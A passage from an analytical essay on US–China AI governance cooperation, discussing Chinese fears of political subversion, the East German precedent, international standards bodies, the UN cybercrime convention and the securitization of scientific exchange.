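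AI is now part of the same worry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article listing six major risks from AI. The first was that AI is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", because hostile forces could use it to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, as Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. A day later, China's internet regulator issued guidance that names loss of control over AI as a core risk. Beijing therefore shares at least one of Washington's worries, loss of control, but it also fears political rumours that many Americans would call free speech. Deng accepted foreign trade despite similar worries, and China is making much the same choice about AI. Cowhig (2026), who translated part of Chen's article in *2026*, points out that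 China still plans to spread AI through industry, schools, hospitals and government.

### Which restrictions have had an effect?

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs), in force since January 2017, put the police in charge of these groups. Earlier rules had left their legal status mostly unclear. A group that wants an office must find an officially approved Chinese body to sponsor and supervise it. A group without an office needs a Chinese partner and a temporary permit for each project. The law prohibits political activity without defining it.

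Before the law, about 7,000 foreign NGOs were active in China, by a common estimate. By the early 2020s, fewer than 1,000 had registered an office. The figures are not strictly comparable, because many groups now work on temporary permits, but the type of work a group did seems to have affected whether it stayed. Many trade associations registered, and so did the Gates Foundation, which works on health. The American Bar Association, which had trained Chinese lawyers, closed its Beijing office shortly before the law took effect.

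Article 53 of the law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between research institutes in natural science and engineering, to other regulations. A university laboratory that tests AI systems with colleagues in Beijing would probably fall under this exception, but a foreign think tank that studies AI policy probably would not.

Espionage rules affect the scientists as well. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law, which had centred on state secrets and intelligence, to cover other documents and data "related to national security and interests". The law does not define these. A Chinese engineer who sent a foreign colleague the records of a dangerous AI failure could not be sure of staying within the law unless the government had approved the exchange. This pushes cooperation into official channels, where the state chooses the participants. An incident channel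 between governments can still work under those conditions, but without the independent scientists who might have told the other side what officials left out.

China's insistence on including non-interference in joint texts has had much less effect. The principle appears in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué between China and Nixon's government, and in many Chinese statements since. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Two weeks after announcing it, China joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which mentions the protection of human rights. Non-interference wording does very little to hinder a safety agreement, but it would be a major obstacle if Beijing decided that inspecting a data centre was interference.

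### Aggression in felt slippers

East Germany had the same fear about West Germany, a richer neighbour that openly hoped to change it. In a July 1963 speech, *Change through Rapprochement*, Egon Bahr, an adviser to West Berlin's mayor, Willy Brandt, argued that trying to topple the East German government was futile because the Soviet Union would not let the country go, and that only the existing regime could make changes. Bahr (1963) called the Berlin Wall a sign of the regime's anxiety and asked whether the West could ease these "thoroughly justifiable concerns" until East Berlin could loosen the border "because the risk is tolerable".

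East Germany's government called this "aggression in carpet slippers" (literally "felt slippers" in German), as translated in *Speech by Foreign Minister Sigmar Gabriel on Egon Bahr’s Tutzing speech* (Gabriel, 2017). Historians usually credit the phrase to Otto Winzer, who became the country's foreign minister in 1965.

The two German states nevertheless signed the Basic Treaty in December 1972, with Bahr negotiating for the West. They agreed to cooperate in science, transport, post and health, among other fields, according to the Stasi Mediathek, an online archive of East German secret police records. Winzer himself presented the treaty to parliament the following June. In *Ein Vertrag von historischer Tragweite*, Winzer (1973) said the West could no longer boycott East Germany without isolating itself. His government had wanted recognition for more than twenty years, and it joined the United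 Nations that September.

East Germany's government also took precautions. At a meeting in June 1972, its negotiator, Michael Kohl, offered to put the words "human rights" into the treaty if West Germany endorsed all the principles of peaceful coexistence, especially sovereign equality and non-interference. The secret police, the Stasi, followed the talks closely, and its minister, Erich Mielke, called them "hard class struggle". A draft speech for him complained that West Germany was using contacts to make the border "permeable" (MfS 1972). The government signed the treaty, but its nervousness led to closer surveillance of East German citizens. The Stasi enlarged its network of informers during these years of détente, to an estimated 200,000 or more by the mid-1970s (Stasi Mediathek).

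Mielke may have been right to worry. Visits to East Germany rose from just over a million a year in the late 1960s to about six million after 1972. In *Vom „Back Channel“ zum „Track 1,5“*, Hans Giessmann, who worked at a research institute in East Berlin, writes that he believes Bahr's approach helped erode the legitimacy of having two German states (Giessmann). But East Germany lasted another seventeen years and collapsed only after Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not save it.

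The parallel between East Germany and China has a serious weakness, because no outside power can pressure Beijing as Moscow could pressure East Berlin. The historian Siegfried Suckut describes how the Stasi warned Moscow that West Germany's policy would subvert the Eastern bloc. Moscow did not want to hear it, and East Berlin complied.

### When is the risk tolerable?

Bahr's remark about tolerable risk can be written as a calculation. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers. A government accepts a safety pact if

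B > p × L

where B is the safety benefit, p is the government's own estimate of the probability that the pact weakens its rule, and L is how much it would lose if that happened. Suppose B is 10 and L is 200. If p is 0.02, the expected loss is 4 and the government accepts. If p is 0.06, the expected loss is 12 and it refuses. The tipping point is 10/200, or 0.05. Because rulers value their rule so much more than any single agreement, a change of four percentage points is enough to sink the pact.

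Announcing a hope of convergence can cause such a change. Suppose Beijing thinks the pact has a 1% chance of weakening its rule if the Americans only want safety, and an 11% chance if they also want political change, because they would then choose participants and propose clauses to promote it. If Beijing sees a one in ten chance that the Americans want political change, the overall probability p that the pact weakens its rule is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02. An American official then tells Congress that the pact will help to open up China. If Beijing now considers the two motives equally likely, p rises to 0.06.

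After Dulles, Clinton and Zoellick, the Chinese leadership is probably already suspicious and would learn little from the speech. But the speech could still do damage inside Beijing, because opponents of the pact could quote it against the officials who negotiated it. It is a separate question whether Americans could honestly keep such a hope to themselves.

The model is too simple, partly because it allows only acceptance or refusal. East Germany signed and then lowered p with non-interference clauses and informers. Beijing can similarly insist on official delegates and a fixed list of subjects. This would be Haas's second kind of learning, retreat from cooperation that spreads too far, except that Beijing would retreat in advance. The fear is therefore likely to narrow agreements more often than it prevents them.

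The model also leaves out the political danger of refusing, since a disaster caused by AI could threaten the Party too. If Beijing estimated that added danger at 0.03, and B did not already include it, signing at p = 0.06 would add a net 0.03 to the risk. The expected loss would be 6, and the government would accept after all.

### Is the fear a pretext?

Some Chinese critics think the Party uses foreign enemies to discredit reformers. Yang Tianshi, a senior scholar who advised China's cabinet, wrote that the drafters of Document No. 9 had mistaken people's legitimate calls for reform for the work of hostile forces, according to Boehler in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire*. Mao's treatment of Peng fits this view, as does Deng's treatment of Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader he removed in 1989 for siding with the protesters.

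Chinese state security detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, in December 2018, days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at American request. Kovrig worked for the International Crisis Group, which tries to prevent wars. A foreign ministry spokesman suggested that he might have broken the foreign NGO law because his organisation had not registered. The detention was almost certainly retaliation, and the law was a convenient justification for it. China released Kovrig in September 2021, within hours of the executive's release.

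But the leadership expressed the same fear in Document No. 9, which the Party did not intend to publish. The Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts* recounts that the journalist Gao Yu, accused of leaking it, had to confess on television to endangering national interests. A court later sent her to prison. Deng also admitted that his own party was partly to blame for the unrest, which would be odd if he only wanted a foreign scapegoat. Most likely the leaders believe in the threat and also find it useful. This matters to a foreign negotiator because reassurance can reduce the leaders' fear but won't stop them from using the threat as a pretext.

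### Cooperation despite the fear

The more important objection is that the fear, sincere or not, has not stopped China from cooperating on shared dangers. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty less than three years after Deng spoke of a war without gunsmoke. It agreed to the AI incident channel in the same month Chen published his warning. Documented cases of Beijing refusing a security agreement because it feared peaceful evolution are hard to find, although its internal records are closed and its diplomats could always give another reason.

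Russia's record is similar. After popular uprisings removed governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005, Russian leaders came to see these "colour revolutions" as Western operations. From 2012, Russia forced foreign-funded groups to register as "foreign agents", and in 2014 Vladimir Putin called the revolutions a lesson and a warning. Yet in 2021 he agreed to extend the New START nuclear arms treaty for five years. He suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine.

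Those treaties required little of Russian or Chinese society. New START let American inspectors into missile bases, where they met officers. The fear has damaged agreements with lawyers, journalists and independent organisations, the contacts through which values might have converged. An AI pact limited to officials and approved laboratories should therefore be acceptable to Beijing, but one that depended on Chinese whistleblowers or a free press to reveal accidents would require what Document No. 9 was written to prevent.

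## Can technical cooperation spread authoritarian norms instead?

Beijing worries that contact with foreigners will bring liberal ideas into China, while some people in democracies fear reverse spillover, in which technical cooperation spreads an authoritarian government's norms abroad. Most of the evidence comes from technical standards, the specifications that let one company's equipment work with another's. Standards bodies resemble the agencies Mitrany wanted, since engineers from rival countries meet there to solve practical problems.

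### How a standard gets made

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency that writes standards for communications networks. Companies and universities can join it and help draft standards, but only governments can vote, according to the UN human rights office's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member per country, a national standards body that may be public or private and nominates experts to the drafting committees. A government agency represents China in ISO and IEC, and China's industry ministry represents it in the ITU, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*.

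Work at the ITU starts when members submit proposals and enough of them commit to supporting the project. A study group then writes a draft, which follows one of two tracks.

| Route | Used for | Who decides | What stops a draft at the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU fast track | Most technical standards | Governments and member companies | Objections from two governments |
| ITU traditional track | Standards with policy or regulatory implications | Governments | An objection from one government |
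| ISO | All international standards | National standards bodies | Support from less than two-thirds of the committee's participating members, or "no" votes from more than a quarter of all who vote |

The ITU avoids formal votes. Campos (2022), in *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T*, recalls that he first saw one after more than 25 years. On the fast track, the ITU posts a finished draft for four weeks and approves it if nobody comments. Campos reports that more than 79% of fast-track standards pass during this period, and that approval takes ten weeks on average. Two governments can therefore block almost any draft, but only if they notice it before approval.

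ITU standards bind a country only once it writes them into its own law. According to the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt them as policy. Richard Wingfield, a lawyer who works on human rights online, told the newspaper that African states lack the resources to develop standards themselves. Many of these countries also buy their networks and cameras from Chinese suppliers, so a standard that Chinese companies helped to write will probably fit the equipment they already own. World trade rules also encourage adoption by requiring governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist.

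### Politics inside a specification

Technical designs had political effects long before China took an interest in them. OHCHR cites the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use and is a convenient place to block a website. The web's original protocol did not encrypt traffic, which made mass surveillance easier.

Engineers have also written liberal preferences into standards. In 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains the internet's protocols, introduced an error code that tells users a page is unavailable for legal reasons, so readers find out about the censorship even though the code doesn't prevent it. The IETF also has a long-standing policy of not considering wiretapping requirements in its work, according to *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) by ITIF, an American think tank that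 favours industry-led standards.

A political choice usually enters a specification as a required feature, a default setting or a list of intended uses. For example, hardly anyone would object to a camera standard that required every system to record the time and place of each image. But if the standard also required a field for each person's ethnicity, manufacturers would build that feature once and sell it everywhere, and every city that bought a compliant system could sort its residents by ethnicity, whether or not it had asked for this.

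### Face recognition at the ITU

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked International Telecommunication Union documents in which the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, among others, proposed standards for face recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation describes a draft that required systems to keep a database of people's facial features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. The draft suggested that police could use the technology to examine people in public places and employers could use it to check attendance. It also proposed comparing a national "fugitive library" with the "local population library" to find wanted people.

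Human rights lawyers objected that the draft went beyond technical specification and into policy. China was already using face recognition to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) observed that this made its standards work look worse. Few critics were present during the drafting. The ITU department responsible for study groups acknowledged that civil society and consumer groups rarely attend standards meetings, and Brookings' *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* states that only Chinese companies were proposing face recognition standards there.

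Work on what is probably the same draft, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), began in November 2017, according to the ITU's record. In March 2020, three months after the leak, the ITU moved the project to the traditional track, where a single government can stop a standard. In April 2021, members agreed to end the work. No reason is recorded, but the timing suggests that publicity and the change of track both contributed to the decision.

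The ITU has standardised more surveillance technology than the rejected face recognition draft alone would suggest. It approved *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019) only days before the leak. Earlier that year it had published *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), which covers systems that analyse large amounts of video to detect events and predict what will happen next. A standard from December 2022 grades the analytical abilities of "intelligent" surveillance cameras. It is not clear that Chinese companies proposed all of these standards, and a shopping centre could use such cameras as easily as a secret police force could.

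### New IP

The second case was far more ambitious. In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU lead the design of a new network protocol system to eventually replace TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. They argued that the existing network was built only for telephones and computers, risked breaking up into "islands", and needed better security.

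*An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T* (Sharp, 2020) examines Huawei's proposal in detail. It is a discussion paper for the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the IETF. Huawei wanted addresses of variable length, which could identify devices, content and even people. It also wanted guaranteed delivery times for uses such as remote surgery, and security built into the network itself.

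The political objection was about who would control such a network. ITIF argues that New IP would have made equipment vendors and state bodies into gatekeepers. OHCHR, apparently referring partly to New IP, warns that permanent device identifiers and more information in each data packet would let authorities track users and cut off particular devices. A government could also want these features for ordinary reasons, such as stopping criminals who forge their network addresses.

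Sharp's objections were mostly technical. The IETF and other bodies were already working on nearly all the problems Huawei listed. Networks usually fail to connect because of business and policy disputes, which a new protocol would not settle, and a protocol incompatible with the internet would create more isolated networks. He also found that parts of Huawei's presentation closely followed a protocol the company had already designed. This suggests that Huawei hoped to sell equipment, regardless of the ministry's aims.

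Supporters renamed the project "Future Vertical Communications Networks" in July 2020, according to Badran (2022). That December two ITU study groups considered whether to start work on it. RIPE NCC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reports in *Status update ITU discussions* (2021) that the proposal had little support beyond its original backers. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, the European Commission, all 27 EU members and associations of telephone companies objected. The ITU needed consensus to go ahead, so the proposal failed.

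China had worked hard to find allies for New IP. ITIF reports that China tried and failed to unite the ITU's Asian members behind the proposal, then persuaded Malaysia to lead the effort, and used technology projects in Africa to win support there. A Chinese engineer, Houlin Zhao, was the ITU's secretary-general throughout. China's failure to get New IP through under those conditions suggests that the ITU is harder to capture than many people feared.

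Badran, who works for the Internet Society, said that after this defeat, elements of New IP came back in 2022 under other names, including a requirement for "intrinsic security" in a resolution on cybersecurity (Drolet, *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC*). Opponents have to contest each new version, because a proponent needs only one to pass.

### AI standards

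The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI standards. The latest detailed figures on China's role are in *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, an expert whom European standards bodies post to China. In December 2025, China had more than 100 registered experts on the committee and led two of its five permanent working groups, on data and on computational methods. Chinese experts had led the writing of six published standards and were leading five more. The committee has published 45, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, so China has led about 13% of them, a substantial share for one country but far from control.

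Some of this work concerns risk. Chinese experts led a standard on the controllability of automated AI systems and are now leading an international guide to the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Alibaba Cloud engineers who contribute to the guide are also the main drafters of a Chinese standard on the same subject. They told colleagues in December 2025 that they would borrow the guide's framework, but that its technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. They expected to change so much that their standard would not count as an adoption of the international text.

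So the two sides can agree on a list of steps for managing risk but carry them out differently. At the same step, a Chinese developer might assess whether a chatbot spreads forbidden political views, while a European one assesses whether it discriminates. Norms have not obviously moved in either direction here. Engineers still benefit. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) notes that a separate Chinese standard on managing AI risk shares an international source with European work. European companies may therefore be able to reuse much of what they do to comply with EU law.

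### Selling equipment or spreading norms?

Chinese companies' stated reasons for this work are mostly commercial. In April 2026 Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi and others met officials from three Chinese government bodies in Beijing to discuss international AI standards. They worried about gaps between Chinese and foreign standards, and concluded that standards had become critical for access to overseas markets. American and European companies have the same motive. The Chinese government also wants influence. In June 2026 an industry ministry official called for China to align with international standards on AI agents and to promote its own standards globally, according to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026).

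The political effect can be harmful even when the motive is commercial. Dahua may only want to sell more cameras, but the police who buy them still get a database of faces. The motive does affect how democracies should respond, because a company that wants sales may drop a feature that drives customers away, whereas a government that wants to spread surveillance would keep promoting it.

Western companies also have a great deal of influence, especially outside the ITU. Americans made up 38.9% of participants in IETF meetings and Chinese 9.7%, according to 2021 data cited by OHCHR. But the United States Studies Centre's *Standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China is now the most active participant in ISO and IEC, while American engagement has levelled off or fallen. Activity is a poor measure of success, however. ITIF judges that China's ITU proposals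 often fail because they are badly prepared and lack broad support.

Adopting a standard does not mean that anyone will use it. In 2012 the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection, which lets network operators look inside internet traffic. The standard included an option to inspect encrypted traffic and barely mentioned privacy. ITIF says it is unclear who uses it. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) warns that the United States could itself undermine the standards system by overreacting to China. If American engineers stayed away from standards meetings, Chinese drafts would face fewer objections.

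### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

A treaty can go further than a standard because it obliges governments that join to change their laws. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, used to be the main treaty on cybercrime. Russia refused to join, partly because the convention lets investigators in one country obtain some data stored in another without asking that country's government. In 2019 Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly to begin work on a global alternative. The vote was 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions, and most democracies voted against.

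Cybercrime is a real shared problem, and democracies took part in the negotiations after losing the vote. The General Assembly adopted the finished convention without a vote in December 2024. It requires members to outlaw offences including hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse images and sharing intimate pictures without consent.

Critics, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, object mainly to the investigative powers. Members must enable their police to collect traffic data in real time and to intercept content for serious crimes, and they can order service providers to keep the surveillance secret. Members must also help each other gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which the convention defines as one punishable by at least four years in prison, even if the crime doesn't involve computers. If a country punishes insulting its president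 with five years in prison, its police could ask another member for a critic's emails.

The other government may refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Defenders stress these safeguards and a clause stating that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. In August 2024, Iran forced a vote on deleting that clause and lost 102 to 23. Defenders also argue that many developing countries had no quick way to obtain evidence from abroad, and that democracies had more influence by staying in the negotiations than they would have had by walking out. Russia's 2021 draft listed more than twenty offences, including extremism and incitement to subversive activities, but the final text omits those two.

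The safeguards protect people best when at least one of the governments wants to use them. Two repressive governments can exchange evidence about each other's exiles with nobody to object. They could do so without the convention, but it gives them a respectable legal basis and perhaps training and equipment.

The UN cybercrime convention is an odd example of authoritarian norms spreading, because its powers to intercept communications come largely from the Budapest Convention, which democracies wrote. Those democracies assumed that independent courts would supervise the police. The UN convention extends similar powers to countries without such courts and leaves most of the protections to national law.

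Seventy-two states, including China, Russia and Britain, signed the convention at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The European Union also signed, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and at the start of 2026 it was far short of forty. The UN convention on organised crime, which had the same threshold, took effect almost three years after signature.

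### How autocracies use international organisations

Police cooperation also features in the best research on this subject, *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2022), which covers 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries between 1951 and 2010. Cottiero and Haggard measured how autocratic each country's fellow members in regional organisations were, on average, then tracked how the country's electoral democracy score changed over the next one, three and five years. Countries with more autocratic fellow members tended to become more autocratic.

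Autocrats may join such organisations because they are already planning a crackdown. Cottiero and Haggard try to account for this by first estimating which governments join which organisations, though results from this method depend heavily on its assumptions. Their figures also imply that 24 of the 29 most authoritarian organisations had arrangements for police cooperation, compared with 12 of the other 38 in the sample. Twenty of the 29 had sent election monitors, and monitors from some of these organisations endorse rigged results.

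Their evidence does not easily apply to standards bodies. They left out organisations that only regulate an industry or profession, such as the Union of Banana Exporting Countries, because they expected these effects only where members deal with "high politics". They also studied only authoritarian countries. The results therefore support the idea that autocracies help each other stay autocratic, but provide little evidence on whether a democracy that shares a technical committee with China will become less free. The results are more relevant to the Cybercrime Convention, which organises police cooperation, than to New IP.

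Autocracies also adopt liberal language. *Enlightened Dictators?* (Hafner-Burton, Pevehouse and Schneider, 2023) examined 48 regional organisations with mostly autocratic members from 1945 to 2015. They were about as likely as democratic organisations to adopt "good governance" mandates (formal commitments on issues such as corruption, human rights and the rule of law). They were more likely to do so when their members depended on outside governments and donors that wanted such commitments.

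Autocratic governments tended to avoid commitments on democracy, human rights, free elections and civil society, and were more willing to accept vaguer goals such as transparency and political stability. A government can use an anti-corruption rule, for example, against a rival. The more autocratic organisations also preferred mandates aimed at countries outside their own membership. Western negotiators should therefore be wary of treating a shared phrase such as "trustworthy AI" as a sign that values are converging.

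### China's plan for AI governance

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its points include data, energy, public services, safety and global consensus on standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC (SESEC, 2025). At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said might have its headquarters in Shanghai. They said its purpose was to help developing countries benefit from AI and to align countries' governance rules and technical standards. Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

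Such work has already started in Shanghai. In July 2026, participants in that year's conference began drafting global guidelines on AI-controlled industrial machines, covering subjects from perception to safety and ethics, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). A UN special envoy spoke at the forum. Rules for factory robots are among the least controversial parts of AI governance, and developing countries have good reason to want help that Western governments have been slow to offer.

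The greater risk comes from the membership and voting rules of any new organisation. New IP failed because its opponents belonged to the ITU and the ITU required consensus. If the United States and Europe stayed out of a new organisation, there might be nobody to object to a similar proposal. Its members could then bring the agreed text to the ITU as the position of dozens of governments. But governments might just as easily join for the training and computing power and ignore the rest of its work.

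In a bilateral agreement on AI incidents, China has no bloc of votes and the United States can refuse any clause. An authoritarian norm would most likely enter through the definition of an incident. If a "serious incident" included the AI-generated political rumours that worry China's state security minister, American officials could end up passing on reports about dissidents who use American chatbots. A definition limited to physical harm, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems would avoid most of that danger, although the two governments could still disagree about what counts as a cyberattack.

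## What happens to scientific cooperation once technology becomes a security matter?

Washington cut its scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union to punish the invasion of Afghanistan, not because it considered the research, on subjects such as wastewater, dangerous. With China, Washington renewed its science agreement almost automatically for decades, until many American politicians came to see the research itself as a threat.

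### How a subject becomes a security matter

Securitization is the political act of presenting a matter as a security threat, which justifies exceptional restrictions on it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), someone with authority, such as a minister, first declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the audience that matters, perhaps voters or other officials, accepts this, the government can take measures that the normal rules would not allow. A declaration that fails to persuade the audience remains only a "securitizing move".

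An issue can become a security matter whether or not the threat is real. Traffic accidents kill far more people than terrorist attacks do, but of the two, only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights. Some critics think securitization theory takes real threats too lightly. That is a fair warning here, because foreign research can help an army.

Buzan and his co-authors place subjects on a scale from non-political through political to securitized. Mitrany wanted governments to move practical tasks toward the non-political end, and securitization moves them the other way. For example, Chinese and American engineers may work together on batteries as well as ever, but once officials regard batteries as vital to national security, they judge the project by what the rival learns from it, and good results become an argument for ending it.

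CASSIS (2025), a research centre at the University of Bonn, compared German and American policy and found that growing attention to research security does not necessarily imply securitization, and that much depends on whether the measures are ordinary or extraordinary. Asking grant applicants about foreign funding is ordinary regulation, while a campaign of prosecutions aimed at one country is closer to what Buzan and his co-authors meant by securitization.

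### The 1979 agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the U.S.–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, their governments' first major agreement, on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as part of an American strategy to counter the Soviet Union, so it had a security purpose from the start.

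Politics also came first in the negotiations, the opposite of Mitrany's order. *From Collaboration to Controversy* (DeMarco, 2024) shows that the Americans saw science as an uncontroversial way to strengthen ties before diplomatic recognition. Beijing had more to gain from the science but insisted on recognition first, partly because it wanted concessions on Taiwan.

The agreement began with a sub-agreement on high-energy physics and eventually grew to include about 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, on subjects from agriculture to nuclear safety. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, from the American think tank CSIS, credits this cooperation with better seasonal flu vaccines and with a study that helped prevent millions of birth defects.

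But the cooperation widened only within science and technology, and some of it created opposition. In 2009 the American and Chinese governments set up a Clean Energy Research Center, which involved more than 1,000 American participants. Officials on both sides praised it, but some American companies complained that it helped their Chinese competitors in electric vehicles. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement that had brought the United States no commercial benefit. American officials had always had such worries, but China was now a competitor that could use the results.

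In 2016 and 2017, DeMarco notes, the governments agreed only to short-term extensions for the first time, ending the routine five-year renewals. The agreement expired in October 2017. The governments extended it retroactively three months later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), and renewed it later in 2018 with new terms on intellectual property. In August 2023 they extended it for only six months while they negotiated, and in February 2024 they extended it for another six. It lapsed on 27 August 2024, and on 13 December they signed a five-year extension backdated to August.

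### What the 2024 version changed

A State Department official told reporters that the new version of the U.S.-China science and technology agreement covered "government-to-government cooperation in basic research", such as earthquake sensor data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The department added that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, lists AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among the excluded fields. The original terms below are from the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange* (1979).

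| Subject | 1979 text | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences, engineering and anything else the parties agreed on | Basic research in areas such as climate, oceans, geology, influenza and air quality |
| Participants | Government agencies, with encouragement for universities and other institutions | Government agencies only |
| Critical and emerging technologies | Not excluded, though export controls applied separately | Excluded |
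| Data | Best efforts to provide access | An annex on transparency and reciprocal exchange |
| Safety of researchers | Best efforts to let them enter and leave promptly | Neither side "should" arbitrarily detain, harass or threaten them, or ban them from leaving |
| Breaches | No procedure | Provisions on disputes, and a right to leave if the other side does not comply |

CSIS says the United States sought all the main changes. Some are improvements. An American geologist doing fieldwork in China has good reason to want a clause on detention, although this one uses "should", which is weaker than the "shall" that treaties use for firm duties. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) criticises the exclusion of private researchers, who are often more vulnerable than officials when relations are bad. It calls the agreement a "narrow and weak bridge" but considers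 it better than nothing.

The exclusion of AI is evidence against spillover. In 2024 the agreement was the broadest technical one between the two countries, with a joint commission, dozens of working arrangements and 45 years of practice. If cooperation in neighbouring fields were going to draw the governments into joint work on AI, it should have happened here. Instead, they had to start the incident channel they agreed on in 2026 separately.

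### The agreement since 2025

The State Department published the new text in April 2025, and by the end of that month the press reported that the department would close the office responsible for such agreements. CSIS described cooperation between the two governments as still "highly constrained". The National Institutes of Health had also barred American grant recipients from sharing their funds with collaborators in any foreign country.

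The agreement remained in place in May 2026, when the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described a narrower framework that still covered public health, the environment and disaster prevention. Most of CGTN's examples of recent contact were student exchanges and seminars, not joint research by government agencies.

In July 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions it accuses of "problematic activities", mainly unauthorised technology transfer. Of the 130 institutions, 88 are Chinese, and the additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two leading universities. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). Two months later, officials from both countries called for deeper cooperation on health, according to China Daily's *China, US call for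 deeper health cooperation* (2026).

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage, but also used it to prosecute academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants by December 2021, and found that courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. The department ended the programme in February 2022 after several prosecutions of researchers failed and critics accused it of racial profiling.

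In a 2023 study, Yu Xie and colleagues reported on a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. There was no matching survey from before 2018, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. The pandemic had also increased hostility toward Asian Americans, so the China Initiative was probably not the only cause of their fear.

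Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) made a better comparison in their study of a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health. They compared American scientists who had collaborators in China to those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the researchers accounted for the quality of publications. Few of these scientists were ever investigated, so the loss seems to have spread well beyond the suspects.

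### Fewer joint papers, but not where expected

Chinese scientists became American scientists' most frequent foreign co-authors in 2015. CSIS reports that the number of joint US-China papers has fallen since 2018, while China's joint work with the European Union has kept growing. The pandemic also disrupted travel between China and Europe, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

In AI, the number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, according to Stanford figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The study links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between China and the United States.

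Raw counts of joint papers can mislead, because both countries now publish far more AI research than they used to. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) used nearly two million AI papers to estimate how often researchers from each pair of countries would write together if they chose partners at random, given how much each country collaborates overall. The United States and China collaborated less than this estimate, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021. Securitization may have widened it further, but it had been growing since long before the China Initiative.

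Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of China's papers with a co-author from any foreign country fell from about 23% in 2018 to 18% in 2025. By her figures, the number of these papers rose from about 140,000 to 230,000 as China's total output more than doubled, so the lower share was not a withdrawal.

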